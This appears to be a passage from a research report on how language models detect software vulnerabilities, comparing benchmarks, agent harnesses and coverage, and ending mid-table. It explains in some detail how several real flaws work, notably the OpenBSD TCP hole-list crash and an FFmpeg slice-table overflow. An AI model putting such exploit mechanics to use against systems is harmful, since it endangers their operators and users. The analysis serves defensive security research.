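Huang and colleagues studied whether extra training on labelled code fixes the problem. They merged PrimeVul with two similar collections to get 436,489 C and C++ functions, all from changes that repaired vulnerabilities. Even so, only 5.7 per cent of the functions were labelled vulnerable. At that share, Opus 4.7's precision in the calculation above would be about 13 per cent.

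The researchers built two datasets from the merged collection, both using the same 24,747 flawed functions. One added 19,418 repaired versions, and the other added the same number of unrelated safe functions. They then used two methods to train five small open models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. One method taught models to give only a verdict, while the other taught them to write out their reasoning first, using examples from a stronger model that had been given the correct answer.

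The table shows the range across the five models.

| Safe functions in training | Safe functions in the test | Reasoning | Flawed functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | No | 80–85% | 22–30% |
| Unrelated | Repaired versions | No | 97–98% | 94–95% |
| Repaired versions | Repaired versions | No | 57–78% | 46–68% |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | Yes | 45–67% | 21–30% |
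| Unrelated | Repaired versions | Yes | 46–69% | 40–65% |
| Repaired versions | Repaired versions | Yes | 46–60% | 41–54% |

The paper calls this failure the "Semantic Trap". Models that seemed competent on unrelated code flagged almost every repaired function as flawed. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they raised fewer false alarms but missed many more flaws.

The figure of 94 to 95 per cent may exaggerate the problem. Both tests drew their flawed functions from the same pool, so the models should have flagged about the same share in each. They flagged 80–85 per cent in the first and 97–98 per cent in the second, so the two test sets can't have contained the same flawed functions. If the researchers split each dataset into training and test portions separately, about nine in ten of the flawed functions in the second test would also have been in the training data. The models might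 then have flagged the repaired versions because they had memorised nearly identical functions as vulnerable.

Training and testing on pairs avoids this difficulty, because the researchers kept both versions of each function on the same side of the split. The results were still poor. Without reasoning, the models were right 56 to 58 per cent of the time. The published rates imply about 57 per cent of the test functions were flawed, so flagging everything would have worked equally well. Training seems mainly to have made the models flag more code. Before training, Qwen3-8B flagged 28 per cent of flawed functions and 25 per cent of repaired ones. After training on pairs with reasoning, it flagged 49 and 43 per cent.

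Models without reasoning did somewhat better when the repair had changed more of the code. In a version of the test that paired every flawed function with its repaired partner, so that guessing would be right half of the time, they scored 51 to 54 per cent on the most similar pairs and 58 to 64 per cent on less similar ones. This is only weak evidence that they relied on surface differences, since a human reviewer would also find a one-character repair harder to notice. Better evidence is that their F1 score fell by about 4 to 7 percentage points after changes that don't affect what the program does, such as new variable names, extra spaces and code that never runs. These changes hardly affected the models with reasoning.

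These results don't show how Opus 4.7 would do on pairs. The five models are far smaller than the ones in the May 2026 test, and Dahiya and colleagues don't say whether their safe functions were repaired versions of the flawed ones. Huang and colleagues argue that size alone is unlikely to solve the problem, but they didn't test any larger models.

### Where the reasoning went wrong

For the models that wrote out their reasoning, Huang and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3.5-plus, compare each wrong answer with a reference explanation and sort the errors into eight types. False alarms and misses had different causes. The table gives the paper's example for each.

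| Type of error | Share of false alarms | Share of misses | Example from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreading the order in which code runs | 32.0% | 6.1% | Qwen2.5-Coder |
| Wrong beliefs about library functions | 17.7% | 5.2% | Qwen2.5-Coder |
| Misapplying the definition of a vulnerability class | 21.7% | 37.0% | DeepSeek-Coder |
| Misjudging concurrency and the lifetime of objects | 10.0% | 24.6% | DeepSeek-Coder |

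In a typical false alarm, a model might overlook an early `return` and conclude that a dangerous line can run when it can't. Concurrency, when several parts of a program run at the same time, causes many use-after-free flaws.

The concurrency errors are some evidence that models miss subtle flaws even when the code is in front of them. But making up a quarter of the misses doesn't mean these flaws are missed at a high rate. If a quarter of all the flawed functions had concurrency or lifetime problems, a model equally bad at finding every kind of flaw would produce the same figure. The paper also warns that these categories describe how one model interpreted another model's explanations. A written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

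### Knowing the rule and applying it

Some bad judgements could come from ignorance. Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, looked for the point at which security knowledge runs out. They tested GPT-4o-Mini, GPT-5-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and small versions of Llama and Qwen on six levels of difficulty, based on a scheme that teachers use to set learning goals:

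1. Recall facts in multiple-choice questions.
2. Identify the flaw in a short piece of code.
3. Explain how an attacker would use it.
4. Repair it and justify the repair.
5. Write a threat report on a small web application.
6. Complete projects from a university course on secure software.

(Levels 2 to 4 also included quiz questions from another course.)

The paper concludes that models do well at the lower levels and much worse at the higher ones, but its results support this for only some of them. GPT-5-Mini answered 84 to 88 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and scored 93 out of 100 on the threat reports. It was the only model to pass all six levels at the strictest threshold. Llama's reports scored below 50.

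A model could score well on the threat report without being able to find a flaw in a large system, because the graders gave points for a clear overview, a description of the architecture and a list of at least five threats. The graders also agreed only moderately on the lower-level answers that they compared, so small differences in those scores are hard to interpret.

At level 2, the researchers asked about the same 100 short Python programs in two ways. All the programs were vulnerable. When the researchers told GPT-5-Mini that the code contained a vulnerability, its answers averaged 4.90 out of 5. When they asked whether there was one, the average fell to 4.08. The other models' averages fell by at most 0.25. GPT-5-Mini could evidently identify the flaws, but did so less reliably when it also had to decide whether the code was vulnerable. Because the test included no safe programs, it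 doesn't show how many false alarms the hint would have caused.

Siddiq and colleagues also collected 51 recurring misconceptions. Some models proposed fixing an IDOR by accepting only POST requests, which changes how the caller sends the identifier but doesn't check who owns the object. A model can therefore name a vulnerability class correctly without identifying which rule the code breaks.

### A rule that nobody wrote

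Sometimes a model supplies its own rule. A January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, describes how a computer scientist had Claude examine `htmltree`, a small Perl script that prints the structure of a web page.

Claude first reported that an attacker could run code by changing `PERL5LIB`, a setting that tells Perl where to look for code. The author rejected this because the setting is meant to control which code Perl loads. An attacker who can change such settings for another user can make many other programs run malicious code.

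Claude then found something that looked more like a real flaw. The script tests each file name with `-f` and opens the file a few lines later. An attacker could supply an ordinary file and, after the test, replace it with a symbolic link, which points to another file. Claude tried this and reported that the script opened the linked file. It called the `-f` test "a security control specifically to prevent symlink following".

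The author checked the manual and found that `-f` only tests whether something is a plain file. In Perl the test also follows links, so a link to an ordinary file passes, and no carefully timed replacement is needed. Claude showed what the script does, but its claim of a vulnerability depended on a prohibition it had invented. An automatic check can confirm that a program opens a certain file, but somebody still has to establish that the program shouldn't open it.

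This was one person's weekend experiment, so it doesn't measure how often models make this mistake. The mistake is the reverse of the one in the airline example, where a model misses a flaw because it lacks the 24-hour cancellation rule. Both errors happen because the code alone often doesn't show what its developers meant to forbid.

### Wrong labels, familiar code and missing context

Researchers usually label functions by finding a change that repaired a vulnerability and marking the old version of each changed function as flawed. Developers often tidy up other code in the same change, so some of those functions were never vulnerable. Huang and colleagues defend their three source collections on the grounds that more than 50 per cent of the labels in each are correct, but nearly half could still be wrong. When the collections disagreed about a function, the researchers used the label from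 the most accurate one, but this can't correct mistakes that the collections share.

Wrong labels would lower even a perfect reviewer's score. If a change only renamed a variable, both versions of the function are safe, but one is labelled flawed, so a perfect reviewer would be marked wrong on one of the two. If a fifth of the pairs were like this, that reviewer would score 90 per cent. If half were, the score would be 75 per cent, still well above what the five small models achieved. Scoring against wrong labels therefore can't explain all of the models' failure, although training on wrong labels may also have made them less accurate.

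Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by writing flawed functions themselves. In *Detecting complex vulnerabilities in real-world code*, Kloc and Moczadło argue that such collections tend to contain simpler flaws and many duplicates, so a model can succeed by learning irrelevant features. They instead collected 500 flawed pieces of code from real projects.

Real code has a different disadvantage, because a model may have seen it in training. The flawed function, its repaired version and the CVE record that explains the difference are often all public. A model that remembers them can give the right answer without analysing the code. It can also raise a false alarm if it recognises a function that was once vulnerable and overlooks the repair, which may have happened in the test by Huang and colleagues.

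Siddiq and colleagues reworded their multiple-choice questions to reduce the risk that models would answer from memory, but acknowledge that similar questions are common online and may have inflated the scores. Rewording makes memorised text harder to recognise, but it can't show whether the same problem was in a model's training data. Testing a model on flaws published after its training ended would be more convincing, provided the developer discloses that date.

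Many functions also can't be judged in isolation. Without any length check, `set_name` would be vulnerable if a visitor could choose `len`, but safe if every caller limited `len` to 63. The maintainers who fixed the original code could look at the callers, but a model given only the function has to guess, much as the agents in Semgrep's 2025 test did when they overlooked access checks in other files.

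In such cases "potentially vulnerable" may be the best available answer. Dahiya and colleagues criticise models for hedging like this when a security team needs a clear verdict. Their complaint is reasonable if the fragment contains enough information to decide, but otherwise forcing a yes or no turns justified uncertainty into a false alarm or a miss. An agent with access to the whole repository could look up the callers if it opened the right files.

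## How many flaws are missed because the model never examines the code?

However well a model judges code, it will miss a flaw in a file it never opens. Its recall therefore depends on how many of the flawed places it examines, and on how many of those it recognises as flawed:

```
recall = (flawed places examined / all flawed places)
         × (flaws reported / flawed places examined)
```

The first fraction is the model's coverage of the flaws, and the second is its recognition rate.

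Suppose an application has 200 endpoints, of which 40 are flawed. A model examines 30 endpoints, including 6 flawed ones. It reports 5 of those 6 and raises 2 false alarms. Its coverage is 6/40 (15 per cent) and its recognition rate is 5/6 (83 per cent), which gives a recall of 12.5 per cent. Its precision is 5/7 (71 per cent). The developer finds that most of the reports are right, fixes those flaws, and could easily conclude that the application is nearly clean. But 35 flawed endpoints remain, and the model never examined 34 of them.

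Another model could have the same precision and recall if it examined all 200 endpoints, recognised only 5 of the 40 flaws and raised the same 2 false alarms. Pointing the first model to the other 170 endpoints would probably help a lot, but the second model has already examined them. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to record which code the model reads, or change which code it reads and see how the results differ.

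### Directing the same model to the code

Semgrep varied what the model reads in a benchmark published in June 2026. It gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a guided prompt and let them search on their own. It also ran Opus inside Claude Security and inside Multimodal. Multimodal first lists the endpoints and dangerous operations, then asks the model about them one at a time. Semgrep's *Operationalizing AI-Powered Detection* (2026) explains that for each location the model gets a "slice" of the program, containing the relevant functions, the calls between them and the path the data takes.

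| Setup | Precision | Recall | Cost per real finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8, guided prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5, guided prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Security | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Opus 4.8 in Multimodal | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

The figures for Opus with a guided prompt are almost the same as in the invented example. When Semgrep directed the same model to listed locations, recall more than tripled and precision barely changed, as you would expect if Opus had overlooked most of the flawed endpoints but judged the ones it examined fairly well.

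If Multimodal shows the model every flawed place, its recall of 43.5 per cent is also the model's recognition rate. If Opus recognises flaws at the same rate when it searches alone, its recall of 12.6 per cent implies that it examined 12.6/43.5, or 29 per cent, of the flawed places. By this rough estimate, Opus missed 71 per cent of all the flaws because it never examined them and another 16 per cent because it misjudged them. About four in five of its misses would therefore be flaws in code it never examined.

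Both assumptions could be wrong. The slices put related code side by side, which may make flaws easier to recognise. If so, Opus has a lower recognition rate when it searches alone, and it must have examined more than 29 per cent of the flawed places. But a model searching alone may choose the most suspicious endpoints, where it is more likely to be right, and in that case Opus would have examined fewer than 29 per cent. It must have examined at least 12.6 per cent, because it found that share of the flaws.

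This limit also helps in judging Semgrep's claim that models fail to notice up to 90 per cent of endpoints. Semgrep doesn't explain in its June post how it measured this. A model that overlooked 90 per cent of the flawed endpoints could have a recall of at most 10 per cent, and Opus's recall was higher. GPT-5.5 could have overlooked 90 per cent, but only if it recognised about nine in ten of the flaws it did examine. The claim might still be true of all endpoints, flawed and safe, if the models were good at picking out the suspicious ones.

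The flaws in the June post were almost certainly IDORs, although the post doesn't name their types either. Ten days later Semgrep described its IDOR benchmark as the dataset it had been using to evaluate coding agents, and gave Multimodal an F1 score of 53 to 61 per cent, a range that includes the 53.5 per cent in the June table. The recall figures also fit the list of 119 IDOR flaws that Semgrep seems to have used for several models, since 15/119 is 12.6 per cent and 11/119 is 9.2 per cent. The results may therefore be weak evidence about path traversal or memory-safety flaws.

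Semgrep sells Multimodal and wrote the guided prompt that the competing models used, but it improved that prompt before the June test. The change roughly doubled the models' recall and cut Multimodal's advantage from seven or eight times to 3.5 times. In May, Semgrep had reported that Multimodal produced 8.2 times as many real findings as Opus 4.6 alone on more than 90 flaws in four repositories. Some of that larger gap evidently came from a weaker prompt. Claude Opus 5 later reached a recall of at least 38 per cent with only a guided prompt, which suggests that newer models may also need less direction.

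Putting a model inside a harness doesn't automatically direct it to more of the right places. Opus found no more of the flaws in Claude Security than it did with a prompt. (Claude Security's cost per finding looks extreme partly because the product searches for many other classes, whose findings the benchmark didn't count.)

Even with direction, Opus missed 56.5 per cent of the flaws. Static analysis might have left some off its list, the model might have judged others safe, or a later filter might have discarded them. Semgrep doesn't say how many were missed for each reason. Direction seems to have helped much less in the hardest repository, where Semgrep reported a "coverage" of 0.15 for frontier models, apparently the share of flaws found, and a recall of 0.21 per scan for Multimodal. The frontier models also reported nearly the same flaws in every scan, so running them again would probably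 have found few others.

### Reading every file

A simpler way to direct a model than static analysis is to show it every file in turn. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, summarised an experiment in which Eddie Zhang compared this method with several others on a flaw in phpIPAM, a program that tracks the addresses on a computer network. The flaw had no CVE, public fix or write-up at the time, so the models can't have memorised the answer.

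According to the CVE Program's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), the flaw lets anyone with access to PHPIPAM's API (the interface other software uses to send it requests) make the server run any PHP file on its disk. It belongs to CWE-98, a class closely related to path traversal because both involve a program failing to control which file it opens. The practical danger was small. The API is off by default, and the record gives the flaw a severity of 2.3 out of 10.

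PentesterLab gives these results:

- Semgrep missed the flaw.
- Strix, an autonomous hacking agent, missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write text).
- Frontier models found it in some runs but not others.
- A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, using a simple harness that went through the repository file by file. The review took 120 million tokens.

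Almost every model recognised the flaw when the review reached the right file, so finding it depended mainly on whether the model examined that file. A more capable model can therefore miss a simple flaw like this one that a less capable model finds.

This is still only one flaw, and PentesterLab doesn't report how many runs or false alarms there were. The file-by-file review also used twice as many tokens as Strix. But the result doesn't seem limited to phpIPAM, since the same harness later found, within eight hours, a previously unknown command injection in myVesta, a control panel for web servers.

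Include Security's *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era* (2026) describes a similar result on an application with many known flaws. The company uses it to test job applicants and has never published the code. When the company's tester just asked Claude Code to find the vulnerabilities, the agent found real ones but stopped well short of finding all the serious ones, and didn't earn enough points to pass. The tester then wrote a short script that had Opus 4.7 review each file separately and required a working attack for every finding. Opus passed in 51 minutes for $29.

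The script changed two things at once. Its demand for working attacks would have raised the score even if Opus had found nothing new, because applicants have to demonstrate each flaw to get full points. Other models also did much worse with the script. GPT-5.4 stopped after 12 minutes, having found half as many flaws as Opus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found only one of Opus's ten. The tester blames the script, which he had developed with Opus, more than the models. GPT-5.5 later found all of the application's high-risk and critical flaws in a different harness.

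### Why agents leave code unread

A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, had an agent search a repository in one session (*Build your own vulnerability harness*, 2026). The context window filled after about an hour. The software around the model then replaced earlier material with a summary, and the model lost information about flaws it had already found.

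Include Security saw the same kind of loss in long conversations with Claude Code. Its answers sounded just as confident after it had lost important details, so the tester noticed only when the advice was obviously wrong. An agent can then treat a file as checked when it retains only a sentence about it.

Even a harness that visits every file can leave code unread. Include Security's tester ran local models with Ollama, a program whose default context window was 2,048 tokens. Ollama truncated his two largest source files without an error message, the model reported nothing for them, and the harness recorded them as clean.

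Agents also stop too soon. Thacker and JD, who look for flaws in companies' websites for rewards, built an agent that spent about twenty minutes on a target and then declared the work finished. Its logs showed that it accepted the first plausible explanation for what it saw and rarely tried another approach. They put it in a loop that turned each weak signal into a new task, which fixed the problem on promising targets but wasted hours on poor ones. They then added a second agent to decide when to give up.

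Their agent attacked live websites instead of reading source code, and it often couldn't log in. At one point it was using 80 per cent of its tokens trying to. Most of the IDORs and other access-control flaws it eventually found were on pages that only logged-in users can reach, so however well it understood authorization, it couldn't find them until it could stay logged in.

Testers may deliberately leave code unread to save money. Having a model read every file means paying for it to process a lot of harmless code, and checking for a second class of flaw with a separate prompt can mean paying for all of it again. PentesterLab argues that local models change this because, once somebody owns the hardware, another pass costs little more than electricity. Local runs can take much longer, though. Include Security's tester eventually matched the Opus result with a local Qwen model, but in about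 seven hours instead of 51 minutes.

### Several flaws in the same file

A model can also report too few flaws when all the code is in its prompt. For *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 source files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens in each of four programming languages. They had a language model rewrite the files to contain 1, 3, 5 or 9 flaws, each from a different class in MITRE's 2024 Top 25. They then gave each file to five models, along with definitions of the 25 classes, and asked them to list every class present.

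The table shows recall, in per cent, for files with 1, 3, 5 and 9 flaws.

| Model | C | C++ | JavaScript | Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94, 62, 54, 46 | 82, 44, 37, 45 | 93, 61, 50, 43 | 51, 40, 51, 59 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 95, 60, 50, 45 | 90, 53, 45, 41 | 96, 60, 49, 41 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91, 55, 44, 39 | 81, 40, 30, 32 | 92, 52, 41, 31 | 49, 36, 42, 49 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70, 24, 21, 15 | 64, 27, 19, 18 | 78, 41, 32, 23 | 47, 31, 40, 45 |
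| GPT-4o-mini | 90, 53, 40, 30 | 80, 34, 25, 24 | 95, 55, 39, 27 | 55, 38, 48, 50 |

(The paper's Python figures for Mistral are identical to its C figures to the last digit, which is probably a copying mistake, so the table leaves them out.)

In C, C++ and JavaScript, every model found a much smaller share of the flaws when a file had three instead of one. The models did keep finding flaws after the first. In C files with 1, 3, 5 and 9 flaws, Llama found an average of 0.9, 1.9, 2.7 and 4.2, so the share it found fell from about 90% to about 47%.

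Python doesn't fit this pattern. Recall started much lower, fell at three flaws and then rose, and Llama's recall was higher with nine flaws than with one. Pushkar and colleagues suggest that having several flaws in Python code may make the models more likely to report them, but they didn't test this.

The decline may look steeper than it was. The researchers describe no check that the rewriting model inserted every flaw they requested. Inserting nine different flaws into a working file is harder than inserting one, and if only six of the nine were present, a perfect reviewer would score 67 per cent. The precision figures are also suspicious, because nearly all of them are 100 per cent. Models usually raise some false alarms, and real source files often contain weaknesses that nobody inserted. The five models are also well behind those of 2026, so the table is at most evidence that models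 tend to list too few flaws, which is another reason to search for one class at a time.

### How Cloudflare keeps track of what its agents have searched

Cloudflare started with a prompt of about 450 lines that told an agent how to audit one repository. A single run found only about half of the flaws that repeated runs found in total, and the ones it found tended to be simpler. This is one company's impression, but it suggests that models may miss subtle flaws partly because the audit stops after one run.

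Cloudflare replaced the single session with many short ones:

1. Three agents map the repository and write down how it works, where attackers could get in and which kinds of attack are plausible.
2. "Hunter" agents each search for one kind of attack. Cloudflare keeps each agent's job small enough to use less than a quarter of its context window.
3. A separate agent, which can't report flaws of its own, tries to disprove each finding.
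4. The harness divides the repository into cells, each combining an area of the code with a kind of attack, such as file uploads and path traversal. A "gap-filling" agent creates new tasks for cells that have had little attention.

A database stores findings as they arrive, so the search doesn't depend on one model's memory of everything found so far. A hunter agent that notices something suspicious outside its own task can start another agent to investigate. These additional agents handle about 9 per cent of tasks overall, and up to about a fifth with some models.

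The harness also reruns a hunter's task when the hunter finds nothing, because a very quick, empty search often means that something crashed. In some cases the model's provider had sent an error message as ordinary text, and the harness counted the job as finished. But clean code also produces empty searches, so some reruns are wasted, and a model asked repeatedly may start reporting weak guesses. The agent that tries to disprove findings is therefore needed to catch them.

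Each gap-filling pass costs about half as much as the first search, and the longest full scan took just over 14 hours. New runs still find new flaws. The list of cells can show that an agent received an assignment, but not that the agent opened or understood every relevant file.

Cloudflare also gave its hunters Semgrep's scanner as an optional tool, but they didn't use it at all in a month. This doesn't contradict Semgrep's results, because Multimodal runs the static analysis first instead of leaving the choice to the model.

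Using several models widens the search too. Cloudflare says that each model finds a different share of the flaws in the same target. *Beyond Fable*, by the security research company SRLabs, reports that four models together found significantly more than any one of them, and that even a much smaller second model added findings.

### When rules decide where to look

Rules can also select which code a very small model examines. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, used such a model to search more than 4,000 C and C++ projects for memory-safety flaws. Their model, Intern-Decision-4B, answers fixed questions about a function with scores rather than text. One such question is how likely the function is to process data from an untrusted source. The model can answer several such questions a second on a gaming computer.

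Ordinary programs choose which functions the model sees. Some search a project's history for security fixes that added a check in one place but not to a similar operation elsewhere. Others look for risky patterns, such as code that writes an amount of data set by the input into a fixed-size buffer. The model scores these candidates, and then more capable agents and human reviewers examine the highest-scoring ones. A finding counts only if somebody can reproduce a crash.

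To measure recall, the researchers randomly selected 75 published memory-safety CVEs and ran the search on the version of each project from just before the fix.

| Stage | CVEs remaining (of 75) |
| --- | --- |
| The harness could read the function that was later repaired | 72 |
| A rule picked out the function | 29 |
| The function survived the limit on candidates per project | 18 |
| The model ranked it in the project's top 25 | 16 |

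The harness missed 59 of the 75 flaws, 57 of them before the model scored anything. Coverage was therefore 18/75, or 24 per cent, and recognition was 16/18, or 89 per cent.

The 89 per cent overstates the model's ability. The lists were short, with a median of 60 functions, so a random order would have put about 11 of the 18 in the top 25. The model also could hardly tell flawed functions from repaired ones. In 71 pairs of C and C++ functions, it gave the flawed version the higher score only 30 times, with 16 ties. In one pair, from cJSON, a library for reading the JSON data format, the repair changed `pointer[0]` to `pointer[position]` in one condition, and the two versions scored 0.307 and 0.294.

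In Semgrep's test a model chose what to read, but here the code was selected using rules whose writers had concentrated on certain unsafe ways of writing to memory. The rules picked out 18 of 41 out-of-bounds writes but only 2 of 8 use-after-free flaws. Static analysis can move the coverage problem from the model to the people who write the rules. It probably works better for IDOR because a program can list all its endpoints, whereas nobody can list every sequence of events that might lead to a use-after-free.

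Dropping the rules and asking this model about every function would produce many false reports. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 15 per cent of flawed functions and 6 per cent of safe ones. If one function in 200 were flawed, only about one report in 80 would identify a flawed function.

The approach still found 187 flaws that the researchers confirmed by reproducing the crashes in small test programs. This doesn't prove that an attacker could trigger every one in the finished software. The researchers didn't record how much larger-model use or reviewer time the confirmation took.

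### What better coverage would cure

Examining more of the code would prevent misses like the one in phpIPAM, where the evidence is in one file and most models recognise the flaw when shown it. It should also help models find the one unprotected endpoint among 300, provided they have information about any central login check. De Wachter and colleagues cite reports from researchers who gave small models the isolated functions containing flaws that Mythos had found. The small models reportedly often recognised the flaws, which suggests that even some celebrated finds depended heavily on examining the right code.

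More coverage wouldn't fix a mistake that the model makes every time it reads the code. Include Security's tester used a harness that showed a local model every file in six deliberately vulnerable applications, and in every run the model missed the same path traversal flaw, which is a simple type of vulnerability. The model found it only after he told it that certain standard functions of the programming language could be dangerous if a user controlled the file name. The hint also produced a couple of extra false alarms. More coverage also wouldn't have helped with the cross-site scripting flaw that every model missed in the WordPress test.

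Flaws that span several files are harder to classify as examined or unexamined. A model reviewing one file at a time would read both files in the `delete_file` example without considering them together. A program with 100 files has 4,950 possible pairs, but static analysis can select the pairs that matter by following calls from one file to another.

It is unclear whether this extra context helps. Include Security's tester gave his model traces of how data moved between files, but the model found no more flaws and rejected no more false alarms than it had without them. His applications were mostly made for teaching, so they may contain few flaws that need such traces, and a larger model might have used the traces better. Multimodal's slices contain similar information and its recall was much higher, but Semgrep changed the locations and the context together, so its test doesn't show which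 helped.

Newer models seem to need less help following code once they are looking at the right part of it. Winfunc, a security company that used the open-weight models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six flaws in the web server NGINX, is removing its instructions on how to trace data and check whether an attacker can reach a flaw, according to PentesterLab (2026). It still tells the models where to look, what counts as evidence, what an attacker might do and what the program must prevent. A model may be unable to find the last two in the code, however much of it the model reads.

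## How did models find flaws that experts had missed for decades?

Winfunc still has to tell its models what a program must prevent. Memory-safety flaws need less explanation, because no program should write to memory it hasn't reserved. Models have found many such flaws in software that experts had tested for years, and the complex ones are the best evidence against the claim that models catch only simple flaws.

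### A number that is both too low and too high

The most famous example is a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The faulty code dates from 1998. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how it went wrong.

The code handles TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses to make sure data arrives complete. TCP numbers the bytes it sends. If some go missing, the receiver can report which ranges have arrived, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, or "holes". Here the list has one hole, covering bytes 11 to 14. When another report arrives, OpenBSD takes three steps:

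1. It checks that the reported range ends within the data it is currently sending. It doesn't check where the range starts.
2. It goes through the list and shrinks or deletes each hole that the range fills.
3. If the range starts beyond the highest byte reported so far, some bytes in between must be missing, so it attaches a new hole to the end of the list.

The missing check in step 1 looks harmless because reporting bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as reporting bytes 1 to 10. But step 3 attaches the new hole to an existing one without checking that any remain. If step 2 has just deleted the only hole, OpenBSD writes through a null pointer and the whole machine crashes.

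This shouldn't be possible in ordinary arithmetic, because no starting position can meet the conditions for both steps. Step 2 deletes the hole only if the range starts at or before it. Step 3 adds a hole only if the range starts after the highest byte reported so far, which lies beyond the existing hole.

TCP's sequence numbers have 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion they start again at zero, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting them and checking the sign of the result. That works if the numbers are less than half that range apart, as genuine ones always are.

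A clock with 16 numbers shows what happens otherwise. The program treats a number 1 to 7 steps ahead of another as later, and a number 8 to 15 steps ahead as earlier. Suppose the hole starts at 2 and the highest byte reported is 5. The number 11 is 9 steps ahead of 2, so the program treats it as before the hole. It is also 6 steps ahead of 5, so the program treats it as after the highest byte. An attacker can supply such a number, which meets both conditions, because step 1 never checks the start of the range.

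This flaw is simple in some ways. The faulty code is in one function, it breaks widely documented rules, and the result is a crash. But it is subtle because a reader has to combine several mistakes that are harmless separately and then notice that an apparently impossible state can occur. An attacker could use the flaw to crash OpenBSD machines repeatedly, but Carlini and colleagues don't claim that it let attackers take them over.

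### A thousand attempts

Anthropic's researchers used a simple harness. Mythos first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. The researchers then started many separate copies of Claude Code, each focused on a different file, with a prompt that amounted to "find a security vulnerability". The agents could run the program to test their ideas. A final agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. Nobody singled out the TCP code, although at least one agent would have been assigned that file.

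About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD found the TCP flaw and produced several dozen other findings, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. They don't say how many runs examined the TCP file, so the model's chance of finding the flaw in any one attempt is unknown.

People may have missed the flaw partly because nobody was looking. Niels Provos, who added the code to OpenBSD in 1998, says in Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon* that most hackers would have skipped it because they assumed others had already searched it for bugs. A flaw can therefore go unnoticed for decades without being hard to find.

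A better example is a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos also found in FreeBSD, a related operating system. It let an attacker take over a file server without logging in. The program accepted up to 400 bytes and copied them into a space with room for 96. This is a worse version of the mistake in `set_name`, and it nearly meets this report's definition of a simple flaw.

Researchers have intensively fuzzed FFmpeg, a library for processing video, so neglect can't explain why they missed the flaw that Mythos found in it. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table holds 16-bit numbers, with 65,535 meaning "no slice", but the counter that numbers the slices can go higher. In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice is numbered 65,535, so the program treats positions that belong to no slice as part of that one and writes outside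 its memory.

Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, so random variations on it would hardly ever reach 65,536. That is probably why fuzzers missed the flaw for 16 years. Someone reading the code doesn't need a video that triggers the flaw to notice that the counter doesn't fit in the table. The flaw wasn't critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

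Models have also found flaws in code that experts had recently read. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the security company Forescout used commercially available models to find four new flaws in OpenNDS, a widely used network program. One was in code that Forescout's analysts had already checked by hand.

### Attempts to find the OpenBSD flaw again

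Ten days after Anthropic published its report, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) described a test of whether other models could find the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws. The five models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each had eight attempts with the full file and eight with only the faulty function. The prompt asked for "the vulnerability", which revealed that there was one.

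None of the 40 attempts with the full OpenBSD file fully explained the flaw. Opus missed it every time. Qwen came closest, naming the right function in all eight attempts, but only once as its main finding.

The models did much better with the function alone. Semgrep scored three parts of the explanation, labelled only by letter. These appear to be the missing check on the start of the range, the wraparound and the empty pointer. Every model except Gemini noticed the missing check in all eight of its attempts. But only 4 of those 32 attempts included the wraparound, and in one of the four DeepSeek concluded that the code was safe. The wraparound makes the crash possible, so a maintainer who received a report without it could reasonably have replied that the dangerous condition can never occur.

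Semgrep's summary that none of the models found the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints" is too strong. Given only the faulty FreeBSD function, Opus and GPT-5.4 identified it as vulnerable and explained part of the mechanism in all eight attempts. Eight attempts are also few compared with Anthropic's thousand. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about two-thirds of the time. Semgrep's models also seem to have answered a single prompt, whereas Mythos could run OpenBSD to check whether a suspected flaw was real.

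Provos then used language models to look for his own old mistake, and described the results in an August 2026 article for APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. He had built a harness in which one agent uses a written journal to decide what to investigate next, and other agents read the code. When he ran an early version on the 1998 code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the flaw just by reading, but couldn't confirm it because the harness couldn't start an OpenBSD machine.

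To confirm it, Provos guided Claude Opus 4.6 manually. Opus wrote a small fuzzer that tested just that function and tried the possible inputs in seconds. According to Provos, the trigger was two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion. Opus then helped reproduce the crash on a complete OpenBSD system.

| Attempt | What the model knew in advance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Mythos | Which file to concentrate on | Found in about 1,000 runs across OpenBSD |
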